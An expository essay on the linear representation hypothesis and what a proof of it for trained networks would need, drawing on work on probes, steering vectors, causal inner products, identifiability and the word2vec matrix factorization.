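# Proving that a trained network's activations preserve the linear semantic structure of its training data

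## The question and the terms it needs

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that a neural network represents the meanings found in its training data as directions in the space of its internal values. Many methods for inspecting and controlling language models assume it is true. Experiments support it for many concepts, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still lists it among hypotheses that are "not yet rigorously proven". A proof would have to specify a class of data, networks and training procedures, and show that this linear structure appears in nearly every training run within that class.

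### How a network turns text into probabilities

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers representing an input, such as a sentence or a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

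An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input, and the activation space is the vector space containing these vectors. A layer with 4,000 units turns each input into a point in 4,000 dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The residual stream after layer 20 is therefore the starting vector for a word plus the outputs of the first 20 layers.

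Training sets a network's weights using examples drawn from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Nobody can write this distribution down for human text, but it has regularities. For example, "king" appears near "throne" far more often than it would by chance. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then makes many small changes to them, each in a direction that lowers the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the examples. Training uses only a finite sample of the distribution.

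For a language model the task is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the loss is low when the network gives high probability to the token that actually follows each stretch of text. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the last step of the calculation with two kinds of vector. The network turns the context x into a vector λ(x), the embedding. It also holds a vector γ(y), the unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two (multiply matching entries, then add) is a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

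P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes the results add up to one.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context's embedding is (1, 2) and that the vocabulary has three tokens, "king" at (1, 1), "queen" at (1, 0.5) and "banana" at (−1, 0). The logits are then 3, 2 and −1, and the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%.

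Now divide the probability of "king" by that of "queen". The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of what remains is

log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(king) − γ(queen)).

So the log-odds between two tokens is always a linear function of the embedding, however complicated the earlier layers are. This is true by construction, whatever the tokens mean. The claim about meaning is that γ(king) − γ(queen) points in the same direction as γ(man) − γ(woman), and that this holds for every other pair of words that differ only in sex. Park and colleagues proved that if this claim is true, a single direction gives the log-odds for all such pairs, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

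### From word vectors to features as directions

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) discovered the parallel differences in experiments on word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, they trained a network to predict words in 320 million words of broadcast news, then examined the vectors it used for its input words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point very close to the vector for "queen".

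They tested this with questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" For this one, they computed better − good + rough and picked the word whose vector had the greatest cosine similarity to the result, meaning the smallest angle with it. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, their largest vectors, trained without any explicit information about grammar, gave the right word 39.6% of the time. Guessing succeeds a small fraction of one percent of the time, and an older technique, latent semantic analysis, reached 16.5% at best on the same data.

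Early on, it was unclear how far the pattern extended. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy questions, but its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger test with other kinds of relation.

The modern form of the hypothesis drops the restriction to words. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks in general represent features as directions, a feature being any property of the input such as a curve in an image or the language of a text. If feature i has the fixed direction W_i and is present with strength x_i, the activation vector is the sum

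x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Whether a picture contains a curve is a highly nonlinear function of its pixels. The hypothesis allows this because it only requires the last map, from the strengths to the activation vector, to be linear. Elhage and colleagues argued that this format is natural for a network because linear operations make up the vast majority of its computation. Their argument makes the hypothesis plausible but does not derive it.

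Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Veitch (2023), in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, already called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom".

### What rests on it

The simplest tool that depends on the hypothesis is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a labelled feature from activations. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on the move lists of Othello, a board game played with black and white stones. Linear probes were right 62 to 75% of the time when predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% of the time when predicting whether it held one of the current player's own stones or an opponent's. The researchers had to find the right labels before linear probes could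 recover the board accurately.

Steering uses the same directions to change behaviour. An engineer adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, and the output shifts towards that feature. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. If a network's features are not directions, we have little reason to expect the dictionary entries to match them.

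Preserving linear structure only partially also causes errors, and *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a formula for them. The paper considers objects with a shape and a colour, and measures the direction from "circle" to "square" once among red objects and once among blue ones. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A probe that learned shape from red objects alone then misclassifies the shapes of blue objects at a rate of roughly Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how well separated the blue shapes are. With k = 2, the error is about 2% when the directions coincide, 16% when α is one half, and 50%, the same as chance, when they are at right angles. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, α levelled off well below 1. A probe meant to detect deception in a language model could similarly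 work on the kind of text its makers tried but do poorly on other kinds.

### The form of the theorem

A guarantee against this can be stated roughly in terms of h(x) and s(x). For an input x, h(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer, and s(x) is a list of numbers representing the semantic structure, meaning the regularities in the data that the network ought to reproduce.

*For every data distribution P in a stated class, and a network trained by a stated algorithm on n independent examples from P, with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples and the random starting weights, there are a matrix W and a constant vector b such that the average of ‖W h(x) + b − s(x)‖² over new inputs from P is at most ε.*

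Each phrase adds a requirement. "For every distribution in a stated class" rules out an argument that works only for one convenient dataset. The class must exclude some distributions, because a network cannot learn to represent a hidden factor that has no effect on the data. "Trained by a stated algorithm" means that the result covers the network that training produces, rather than the best one that exists. The number n must be finite, and a useful theorem gives its size. The δ allows for an unlucky sample or initialization. With δ = 0.01, the probability that a training run fails is at most 1%.

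The theorem has to let the matrix W differ from run to run. Park and colleagues point out that multiplying all the unembeddings by any invertible matrix and applying the inverse transpose to the embeddings leaves every probability unchanged. Within a run, however, the same W must work for all inputs. The error bound ε has to be judged against the variance of s(x). Always guessing the mean of s(x) already achieves an error equal to that variance, so a theorem with a larger ε would be trivial.

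Parts of this template exist in earlier work. Lee and colleagues define linear representation by an average error of at most ε for one model, layer, feature and dataset. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) use a tolerance ε to compare the representations of two trained networks. They assume that both networks minimise the loss on unlimited data, so n and δ do not appear.

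Statistical learning theory supplies the missing letters. One bound that Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, reproduce in their survey of language-model theory limits the error in a model's estimated probabilities to

3 √[(log N + log(1/δ)) / n],

where N measures how rich a set of distributions the model can express. Reliability is cheap in such a bound: lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 7.6. Accuracy costs more, since halving the error takes about four times the data. The bound concerns the probabilities that come out of the model, and a guarantee about activations needs a further argument.

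*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) contains a theorem with nearly the required form. It covers a small ReLU network trained by gradient descent on at least Cd examples, and its result holds with probability at least 1 − Ce^(−cd), where d is the number of input coordinates and C and c are constants. But the network has only two hidden units, the target function is itself linear in the input, and the setting includes nothing comparable to the meaning of a text.

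### The steps of a proof

Getting from there to a real network takes eight pieces of work.

1. A precise claim. The statement has to fix the layer, the features and the sense of "linear", on which researchers differ. In the words of *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

2. The optimum. One asks what the representation looks like in a model that does its task as well as any model of its kind could. For word vectors there is an explicit answer: Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the geometry from counts of which words occur together.

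3. The near-optimum. Real training stops short of the best possible loss, so nearly optimal predictions would have to imply a nearly optimal representation. They need not. Nelson and colleagues cite a result that two models can be close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, while their embeddings are far apart.

4. The data's factors. All the best networks could share one representation that has no connection with meaning. A proof has to tie it to latent factors, the unobserved variables that helped to generate the data. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) has a theorem of this type for classifiers with enough capacity: the best one recovers the latent variables that matter for the classification, up to linear mixing.

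5. The training algorithm. Where several solutions fit the data equally well, the algorithm decides among them. Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent lines up the unembedding differences for a concept, in a simplified problem that holds the embeddings fixed.

6. Finite data. Results about the optimum usually assume the whole distribution, and n and δ have to come back in.

7. Hidden layers. The softmax formula constrains the final embedding directly and the earlier layers only through it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) has an example with a two-layer linear network, in which the hidden representation changes continuously while the output stays the same. This gap matters in practice, because according to Lee and colleagues the theory covers the last layer and the experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle ones.

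8. Capacity. A language has more features than a layer has dimensions, and the network may have to store them in superposition, as directions that are only nearly at right angles.

### Why successful examples are not enough

A proof is still needed despite hundreds of successful probes, because each probe concerns one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. Lee and colleagues argue that nothing carries over automatically when any of the four changes. Evidence that sex is linear in one model is not evidence that truthfulness is, and the next model may have different data and a different architecture. Estimating δ would require repeating the training many times, so a probe on a single trained network cannot provide an estimate. The weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, cannot be refuted, because any feature that fails the test can be counted as an exception.

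The strong form, that all features are directions, already has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list one kind of recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion's, and some language models that place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Some other relations have no known linear form. Jack Merullo and colleagues found linear forms for relations between pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive.

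These failures are probably more useful to someone writing the theorem than another success would be. The rare pairs suggest that the class of distributions needs a condition on frequency. The circle of months shows that linearity can depend on the choice of s(x). Karkada and colleagues attribute the circle to how often two months occur together, which depends only on the time between them. No single direction can pass through the months in order and return to January, but the sine and cosine of the time of year are both linear functions of position on the circle. The representation is therefore linear if s(x) is the sine and cosine, but not if it is the month's number.

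## Stating the claim precisely

As the circle of months shows, a claim of linear structure is neither true nor false until we define the semantic structure s(x). We must also define what "reproduces linearly" means. Researchers have defined both in several ways, and a proof for one pair of definitions does not automatically apply to another.

### What counts as semantic structure

One choice is the latent factors that helped generate the data. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a latent variable with finitely many values, such as tense, plurality, sentiment or topic, and assumes that these variables together generate both the context and the next token. This definition suits a theorem because the factors are part of the description of the training distribution. But nobody can observe the factors, so nobody can check directly that a real dataset has them.

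Latent factors also need not be concepts that people use. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) distinguishes the factors in the world that cause an input, the machine's internal variables, and the human observer's own vocabulary of concepts. In the paper's example, pigment and lighting cause an apple's appearance. Redness does not, but people understand it easily because the concept is useful to them.

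Recovering every latent factor linearly does not guarantee that a network represents human concepts linearly. For example, if two independent factors each equal 0 or 1 with probability one half, and people have a word for "exactly one of them is 1", that label is uncorrelated with either factor. The best linear predictor of the label from the factors guesses one half every time, and its mean squared error of 1/4 equals the label's variance. A theorem about factors therefore applies to a human concept only with a further assumption about how the two are related.

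In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) assume that each observation X is some nonlinear function of a latent vector Z, and define a simple concept as a direction a in the latent space. For instance, the images containing red of intensity b are those with a·Z = b. They do not assume that Z is the true mechanism behind the data, and they try to recover only the chosen concepts. But they build linearity into the definition, which they justify with experiments on trained networks. A proof that trained networks represent concepts linearly would be circular if it started from that definition.

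Word attributes, such as number or tense, are easier to observe, and they suit word vectors because each word has one vector. But they leave out properties of whole passages, such as truth or tone, and they give "bank" the same attributes whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution.

Park and colleagues use counterfactual pairs, outputs that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen". They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word cannot make both switches at once. Pairs isolate a concept well, but many features have no pairs. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, since the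 bridge has no obvious counterpart.

Human labels are the usual choice for probes because people can label anything they can judge. But these labels miss features nobody thought to label, and a probe can also learn features that tend to occur with the label. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also learn to detect gender. The same label can also mean different things in different studies. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" is the change from "king" to "queen" in one study and a bias in sentences about nurses in another.

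### Four meanings of "linear"

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) weakens the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis to cover "all or the vast majority" of features instead of all of them. Isolated counterexamples, such as the representation of months in a circle, therefore no longer refute it. But testing it now requires counting a network's features, and it is unclear how to do that.

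Neither the strong nor the weak version specifies what it means for a single feature to be linear. There are at least four possible meanings, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* compares them by changing the coordinates of the activation space. The change replaces every activation vector h with h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a constant vector. This loses no information, and a later layer could undo it. Under each meaning of "linear", the object that represents the feature must change according to a specific rule for the claim to stay true. In the table, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

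| Meaning of "linear" | What represents the feature | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | a displacement v | Av |
| Linear decodability | a probe w and a constant c | A⁻ᵀw, with constant c − (A⁻ᵀw)·t |
| Sum of feature vectors | a vector Wᵢ, in a sum with constant b | AWᵢ, with constant Ab + t and unchanged strengths |
| Subspace | a line, plane or larger subspace U | AU, of the same dimension |

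For a constant offset, such as the one from "man" to "woman", the shift t cancels in the subtraction, so only A matters. Linear decodability means that w·h + c gives the feature. If A doubles a coordinate, the probe has to halve its weight on that coordinate, which is why the inverse appears.

The claim that an activation is a sum of feature vectors needs an extra condition, because any vector is a sum of multiples of the coordinate axes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the activation as Dz(x), where the columns of the matrix D, called the dictionary, are the feature vectors and z(x) lists their strengths. It requires the strengths to be non-negative, with at most K of them non-zero. The paper proves that if the data cover every combination of features, any different dictionary that efficiently trades off its size against the length of its descriptions must use at least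 2K features for some input.

The subspace version allows a feature to have more than one dimension. For example, the months occupy a plane, and an invertible linear map maps planes to planes.

A representation can fit one of these senses of linearity well and another poorly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector representing a feature and the probe that reads it can be nearly perpendicular. For example, suppose two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). A probe for the first feature must give 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second. The only such probe is (1, −10), which is about 84 degrees from (1, 0). The paper also proves that this cannot happen if the vectors and probes all have lengths close to 1.

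### Why a steering vector is not a probe

A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number. They are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as a list of d numbers.

Suppose a network has two activation coordinates, and a second network is identical except that its second coordinate is 10 times as large and the next layer divides that coordinate by 10. The two networks compute the same function. In the first, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. In the second, they become (1, 10) and (1, −10), which point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98.

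A probe with weights (1, 1) outputs 5 on the activation (3, 2). In the second network, the activation is (3, 20) and the adjusted probe is (1, 0.1), which also outputs 3 + 2 = 5. The two probes' outputs match in this way on every input. The steering vector, however, has changed from (1, 1) to (1, 10). The probe weights and the steering vector were identical in the first network, but the cosine between them in the second is only 0.2.

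No other way of converting probes into displacements avoids this. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that in two or more dimensions, the only conversion that respects every invertible change of coordinates is the one that always gives zero. In two dimensions, for example, a probe that reads the first coordinate gives the same readings if we add any multiple of the first coordinate to the second, or if we double the second. The displacement assigned to this probe must therefore stay the same under both changes. The first change forces the displacement's first entry to be zero, and the second change forces its second entry to be zero.

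Researchers nevertheless often steer with probe weights. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a "type mismatch" and propose a correction for the final layer. Each embedding gives a probability to every possible next token, and averaging the tokens' unembeddings with these probabilities as weights gives an average unembedding. Their method, dual steering, adds a multiple of the probe vector to that average and then looks for an embedding that produces the new average. They prove that dual steering can reach the embedding that changes the predictions least, as measured by KL divergence, among all embeddings with a given probe reading.

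They tried both methods on the language model Gemma-3-4B, using a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". They wanted to change the next verb to the third person. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while plain addition of the probe vector moved much of it onto the unrelated word "to" along the way. Plain addition worked better with a difference between average embeddings, as one would expect, since such a difference is a displacement.

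### Which changes of coordinates a claim survives

A group of transformations is a collection whose members can be combined and reversed without leaving the collection. The affine group contains every map h ↦ Ah + t with A invertible. The similarity group allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, and the isometry group also excludes scaling.

Affine maps preserve the dimension of a subspace, whether points lie on one line, and whether one subspace contains another, but not angles or lengths. Similarities also preserve angles, and therefore cosines and orthogonality. Isometries preserve lengths and distances as well. Stretching one coordinate by 10 is affine but not a similarity, so it left the probe working but changed the right angle.

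A theorem that determines a representation only up to an arbitrary linear map gives no information about angles or lengths. It may establish that sex and language are each linearly decodable, but it cannot show that their directions are orthogonal or how long a steering vector should be.

The architecture limits how small a group one may choose. In a transformer's attention mechanism, the query and key vectors affect the output only through their inner products. In the basic design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose therefore leaves the model's function unchanged. This can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine is not a property of the function. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* applies this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff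 can discard different tokens under two settings of the weights that compute the same function.

A trained network has definite angles between its directions, but these are facts about one training run until someone shows that they recur in others. Jiang and colleagues observed that unrelated concepts in the language model LLaMA-2 often have nearly orthogonal unembedding directions, although the training objective does not determine the ordinary inner product. They connect this to the fact that a concept's embedding and unembedding directions tend to align. A guarantee about angles would have to prove that the training algorithm produces a regularity of this kind, because the loss alone does not imply one.

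### The causal inner product

Another way to get angles is to choose the inner product. An inner product on a d-dimensional space has the form uᵀMv for some symmetric positive definite matrix M, and M is the identity for the ordinary one. In the stretched network, taking M to be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01 gives (1, 10) and (1, −10) an inner product of 1 − 1 = 0, so the two vectors are perpendicular again.

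Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. A concept's unembedding direction, for example "queen" minus "king", acts on embeddings as a probe. Its embedding direction is a steering vector that changes the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds for causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that multiplying by the inner product's matrix M converts the probe into the steering vector, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

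To calculate M, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are independent across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly picked word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. If a change of coordinates multiplies all the unembeddings by A, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, the factors of A cancel, and the inner product keeps its value. The angles it gives are therefore safe from the stretching problem. They still involve a choice. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d concepts orthogonal fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues set the remaining d numbers to the simplest values and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

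"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the result on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, apart from related ones such as different verb forms. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In similar contexts, adding this vector barely changed the odds of "King" against "king".

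The near-orthogonality is the weakest part of this evidence. Lee and colleagues report that Golechha and colleagues showed random vectors are also nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, and that rescaling by the covariance can itself produce the effect. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.016. The steering result is also limited, because constant odds between two words do not mean constant probabilities. As Park, Nief and colleagues point out, both words can lose probability to a third while the odds between them stay the same.

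A more basic objection is that the construction relies on unembeddings, so it covers only the final layer. Park and colleagues state this limit, and Lee and colleagues object to using Park's result to justify probes in middle layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes an inner product for internal representations, under which their basic units, or "atoms", are orthogonal to each other.

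Any definition by orthogonality is limited by the number of dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case: three independent concepts cannot all be orthogonal in a plane. Whatever the choice of M, a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so a model with more than d separable concepts, each with its own direction, has no exact causal inner product.

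### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues want a statement that an experiment could refute. Their definition starts by fixing a model, a layer, a set of inputs with a probability distribution, and one feature. Specifying the feature means giving its correct value y(x) for every input, a loss ℓ that scores wrong answers, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at that layer if there are a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

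E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the inputs. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the left side is the probe's error rate.

We can't say whether the Othello network represents the board linearly until we specify the labels. With a tolerance of 5%, the feature "my stone or yours" passes at the fourth of the network's seven layers, but the feature "black or white" fails on the same games.

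A fixed tolerance is also a stricter requirement than a significance test. Lee and colleagues describe a study that tested whether linear decoders could predict attributes such as an object's size and position from a vision network's activations better than chance. A positive result shows that some linear signal exists, but it does not bound the error. A decoder that is right 55% of the time on a two-way choice can pass such a test if the sample is large enough.

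The inequality expresses what Lee and colleagues call representation formation, meaning that the feature has become readable from the activations. They separate this from representation use, which requires that a specified change to the representation produces the matching change in the model's output. A feature can be formed without being used. For example, a layer could encode the day of the week along a direction that the next layer multiplies by zero. A probe would recover the day perfectly, but changing it in the activations would not affect the output. The theorem outlined earlier is about formation, so showing use would require intervening on the network.

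### Agreement between networks and agreement with the data

Lee and colleagues' definition applies to one trained network, but theorems usually cover every network that minimises the loss. Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that such a set of networks can have. Let f and f′ be the representation functions of any two minimisers, each mapping an input to D numbers, and let H be a group of transformations of D-dimensional space.

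The representation is *statistically identifiable* up to H if, for every such pair, some transformation g in H gives f = g∘f′, meaning that applying g to the second network's representation yields the first's. It is statistically identifiable to within ε if

‖f − g∘f′‖ ≤ ε.

*Structural identifiability* brings in the latent factors. Let u(x) be the factor values that make the input x most probable. The representation identifies u up to H, to within ε, if for every minimiser f some g in H gives

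‖g∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

The exact version has ε = 0. In both definitions the norm is the largest error over all inputs, ignoring sets of probability zero, so it is stricter than an average.

Only the structural definition contains u, so only it concerns the data's meaning. Nelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a straight line fitted to nonlinear data. For example, let x be uniform between −1 and 1 and let y equal x² plus noise. With unlimited data, every least-squares fit gives the same line, y = 1/3. The fit is therefore identifiable in the statistical sense, but it shows none of y's dependence on x.

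The converse does hold, because if two networks each match u after a transformation, mapping the first to u and then back to the second shows that they match each other. With isometries, two networks that are each within ε of u are within 2ε of each other. With general linear maps, the bound grows to 2Cε, where C measures how much the maps back from u can stretch a vector, and this bound may be too large to be useful.

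The choice of H determines how strong a structural result is. Nelson and colleagues also consider signed permutations, which only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. With this choice of H, each coordinate of the representation is one latent factor, up to sign. If H instead consists of linear maps, each factor is a weighted sum of coordinates, and a probe has to find the weights. Allowing shifts as well turns the linear case into the requirement that W h(x) + b be close to s(x), with s(x) = u(x). But the definition gives u and the representation the same number of dimensions, D, so as it stands it does not cover a network that stores more factors than it has dimensions.

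## Proving it for word embeddings

Researchers have carried the argument furthest for word embeddings. A word-embedding model learns one vector for each word from counts of which words appear near each other. It has no hidden layers, so the activation vector h(x) is the vector for the word x. The argument goes from the counts to a matrix, from the matrix to the vectors that training produces, and from those vectors to attributes such as sex or number. Each step has a proof or something close to one, but the steps rest on different assumptions.

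### The matrix behind word2vec

The best-studied model is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Its usual version gives each word two vectors, w for when it is the central word and c for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair of neighbouring words, training adds k fake pairs in which the neighbour is a random word. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + exp(−w·c)), and training adjusts the vectors to make these estimates accurate.

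Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out the best values of the inner products. Suppose a pair turns up a times among the real pairs and b times among the fakes. The best probability is then a/(a + b), which the model gives when w·c = log(a/b). Since b is k times the number of meetings we would expect by chance, this means

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k, where PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))].

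Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if they were independent. Suppose a text has a million pairs, with "king" in 1,000 of them and "throne" in 500. If the words were independent, they would be expected to occur together 0.5 times. If they occur together 50 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is 4.6. With k = 5, the best inner product is 4.6 − log 5, or about 3.0. Word2vec therefore approximately factorizes the PMI matrix shifted by log k, which means it approximates a table with an entry for every pair of words as the product of two much smaller tables of vectors.

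The derivation assumes that each inner product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires a very large number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion pairs, but two sets of 500-dimensional vectors contain only 190 million numbers. The model generally can't fit every pair exactly, and its loss gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs. Pairs that never occur together are another difficulty, because their PMI is minus infinity.

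Levy and Goldberg also took a shifted PMI matrix, replaced its negative entries with zero, and computed the best low-dimensional approximation directly. With k = 15, the resulting vectors missed the optimal value of word2vec's objective by about 266%, compared with 6 to 8% for word2vec. Yet the factorization did at least as well as word2vec on tests of word similarity, but worse on analogies. Distance from the optimal loss was therefore a poor guide to how much semantic structure a model's vectors had.

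### Following the training

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found out which compromise training reaches, for a slightly altered word2vec. They gave each word one vector instead of two, replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate when the inner products are small, and chose weights that make all pairs count equally. They then proved that the loss equals, up to constants, the squared distance between the table of inner products and a matrix M\*. If r is the ratio P(w, c)/(P(w)P(c)), the corresponding entry of M\* is

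2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

For r = 1.5 this is 0.400, almost the same as the PMI of 0.405. For r = 100 it is only 1.96, compared with a PMI of 4.61, and for two words that never co-occur it is −2 instead of minus infinity.

The best d-dimensional vectors come from the eigenvectors of M\*. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Here an eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and a large eigenvalue means that this pattern of numbers accounts for much of the co-occurrence. The kth coordinate of a word is its entry in the kth eigenvector multiplied by √λₖ, where λₖ is the kth largest eigenvalue. If the top d eigenvalues are not negative and the last of them is larger than the next one, this solution is unique up to rotations and reflections of the whole set of vectors. These preserve angles, so the angles between the best word vectors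 depend on the corpus and not on the training run.

The same paper follows the vectors through training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The variance of the vectors along the kth pattern starts at a tiny value s₀², grows along an S-shaped curve, and levels off at λₖ. It reaches half its final value at about time

τₖ = (1/λₖ) log(λₖ/s₀²).

If s₀² is one millionth, the model learns a pattern with eigenvalue 10 at time 1.6 and a pattern with eigenvalue 1 at time 13.8. It learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, so stopping training early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

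Karkada and colleagues checked the approximation on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional vectors. Ordinary word2vec answered 68.0% of a standard set of analogy questions correctly, and the altered version answered 65.1%. Directly factorizing M\* gave 66.3%, compared with only 8.4% for the PMI matrix. The first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the words with the closest vectors no longer had an obvious theme.

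The formula for the training path has been fully proved only for initial vectors that already line up with the top eigenvectors. For random initial vectors, Karkada and colleagues derived that, as the initial size shrinks to zero, the path is the same with high probability over the random starting weights, as in the guarantee we want. But the derivation discards terms that become small, and they leave a rigorous bound on those terms to future work. The derivation also doesn't give the error for a starting size above zero, and it takes the co-occurrence probabilities as known, ignoring the sampling noise in real counts.

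The theorem doesn't depend on what words mean. It applies to any corpus, including one in which someone has replaced every word with another at random, and the vectors then follow whatever patterns that corpus has. Deriving semantic structure from M\* requires an assumption about language.

### A random walk through topics

In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) assumed that text is generated from a hidden vector c of length 1, which represents the current topic and drifts slowly through d dimensions. At each step, the next word is w with probability proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is a fixed hidden vector for that word. The word vectors are drawn at random. Their directions are uniformly distributed, and their lengths vary within a limit so that some words can be much more common than others.

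Two neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic. Their joint probability is therefore approximately the average over topics of exp(c·(v_w + v_w′))/Z², where Z is the sum of exp(c·v) over the vocabulary. In general Z changes with the topic and makes this average intractable. The central lemma is that Z is almost constant. With V words in the vocabulary, it varies by a fraction of roughly 1/√V over all but a tiny proportion of topics. Treating Z as a constant and c·(v_w + v_w′) as approximately Gaussian gives

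log P(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/2d − 2 log Z,

log P(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖²/2d − log Z.

Subtracting the two words' log probabilities from the log probability of the pair gives PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′/d. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's derivation, this explains why vectors with a few hundred dimensions can closely approximate a PMI matrix with tens of thousands of rows.

The high probability in the lemma is the chance that a language with randomly drawn hidden word vectors has a nearly constant Z. Arora and colleagues prove nothing about δ, the chance that a training run fails. Fitting vectors to the counts under their model is a weighted factorization problem that is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but a standard gradient method seemed to work in their experiments.

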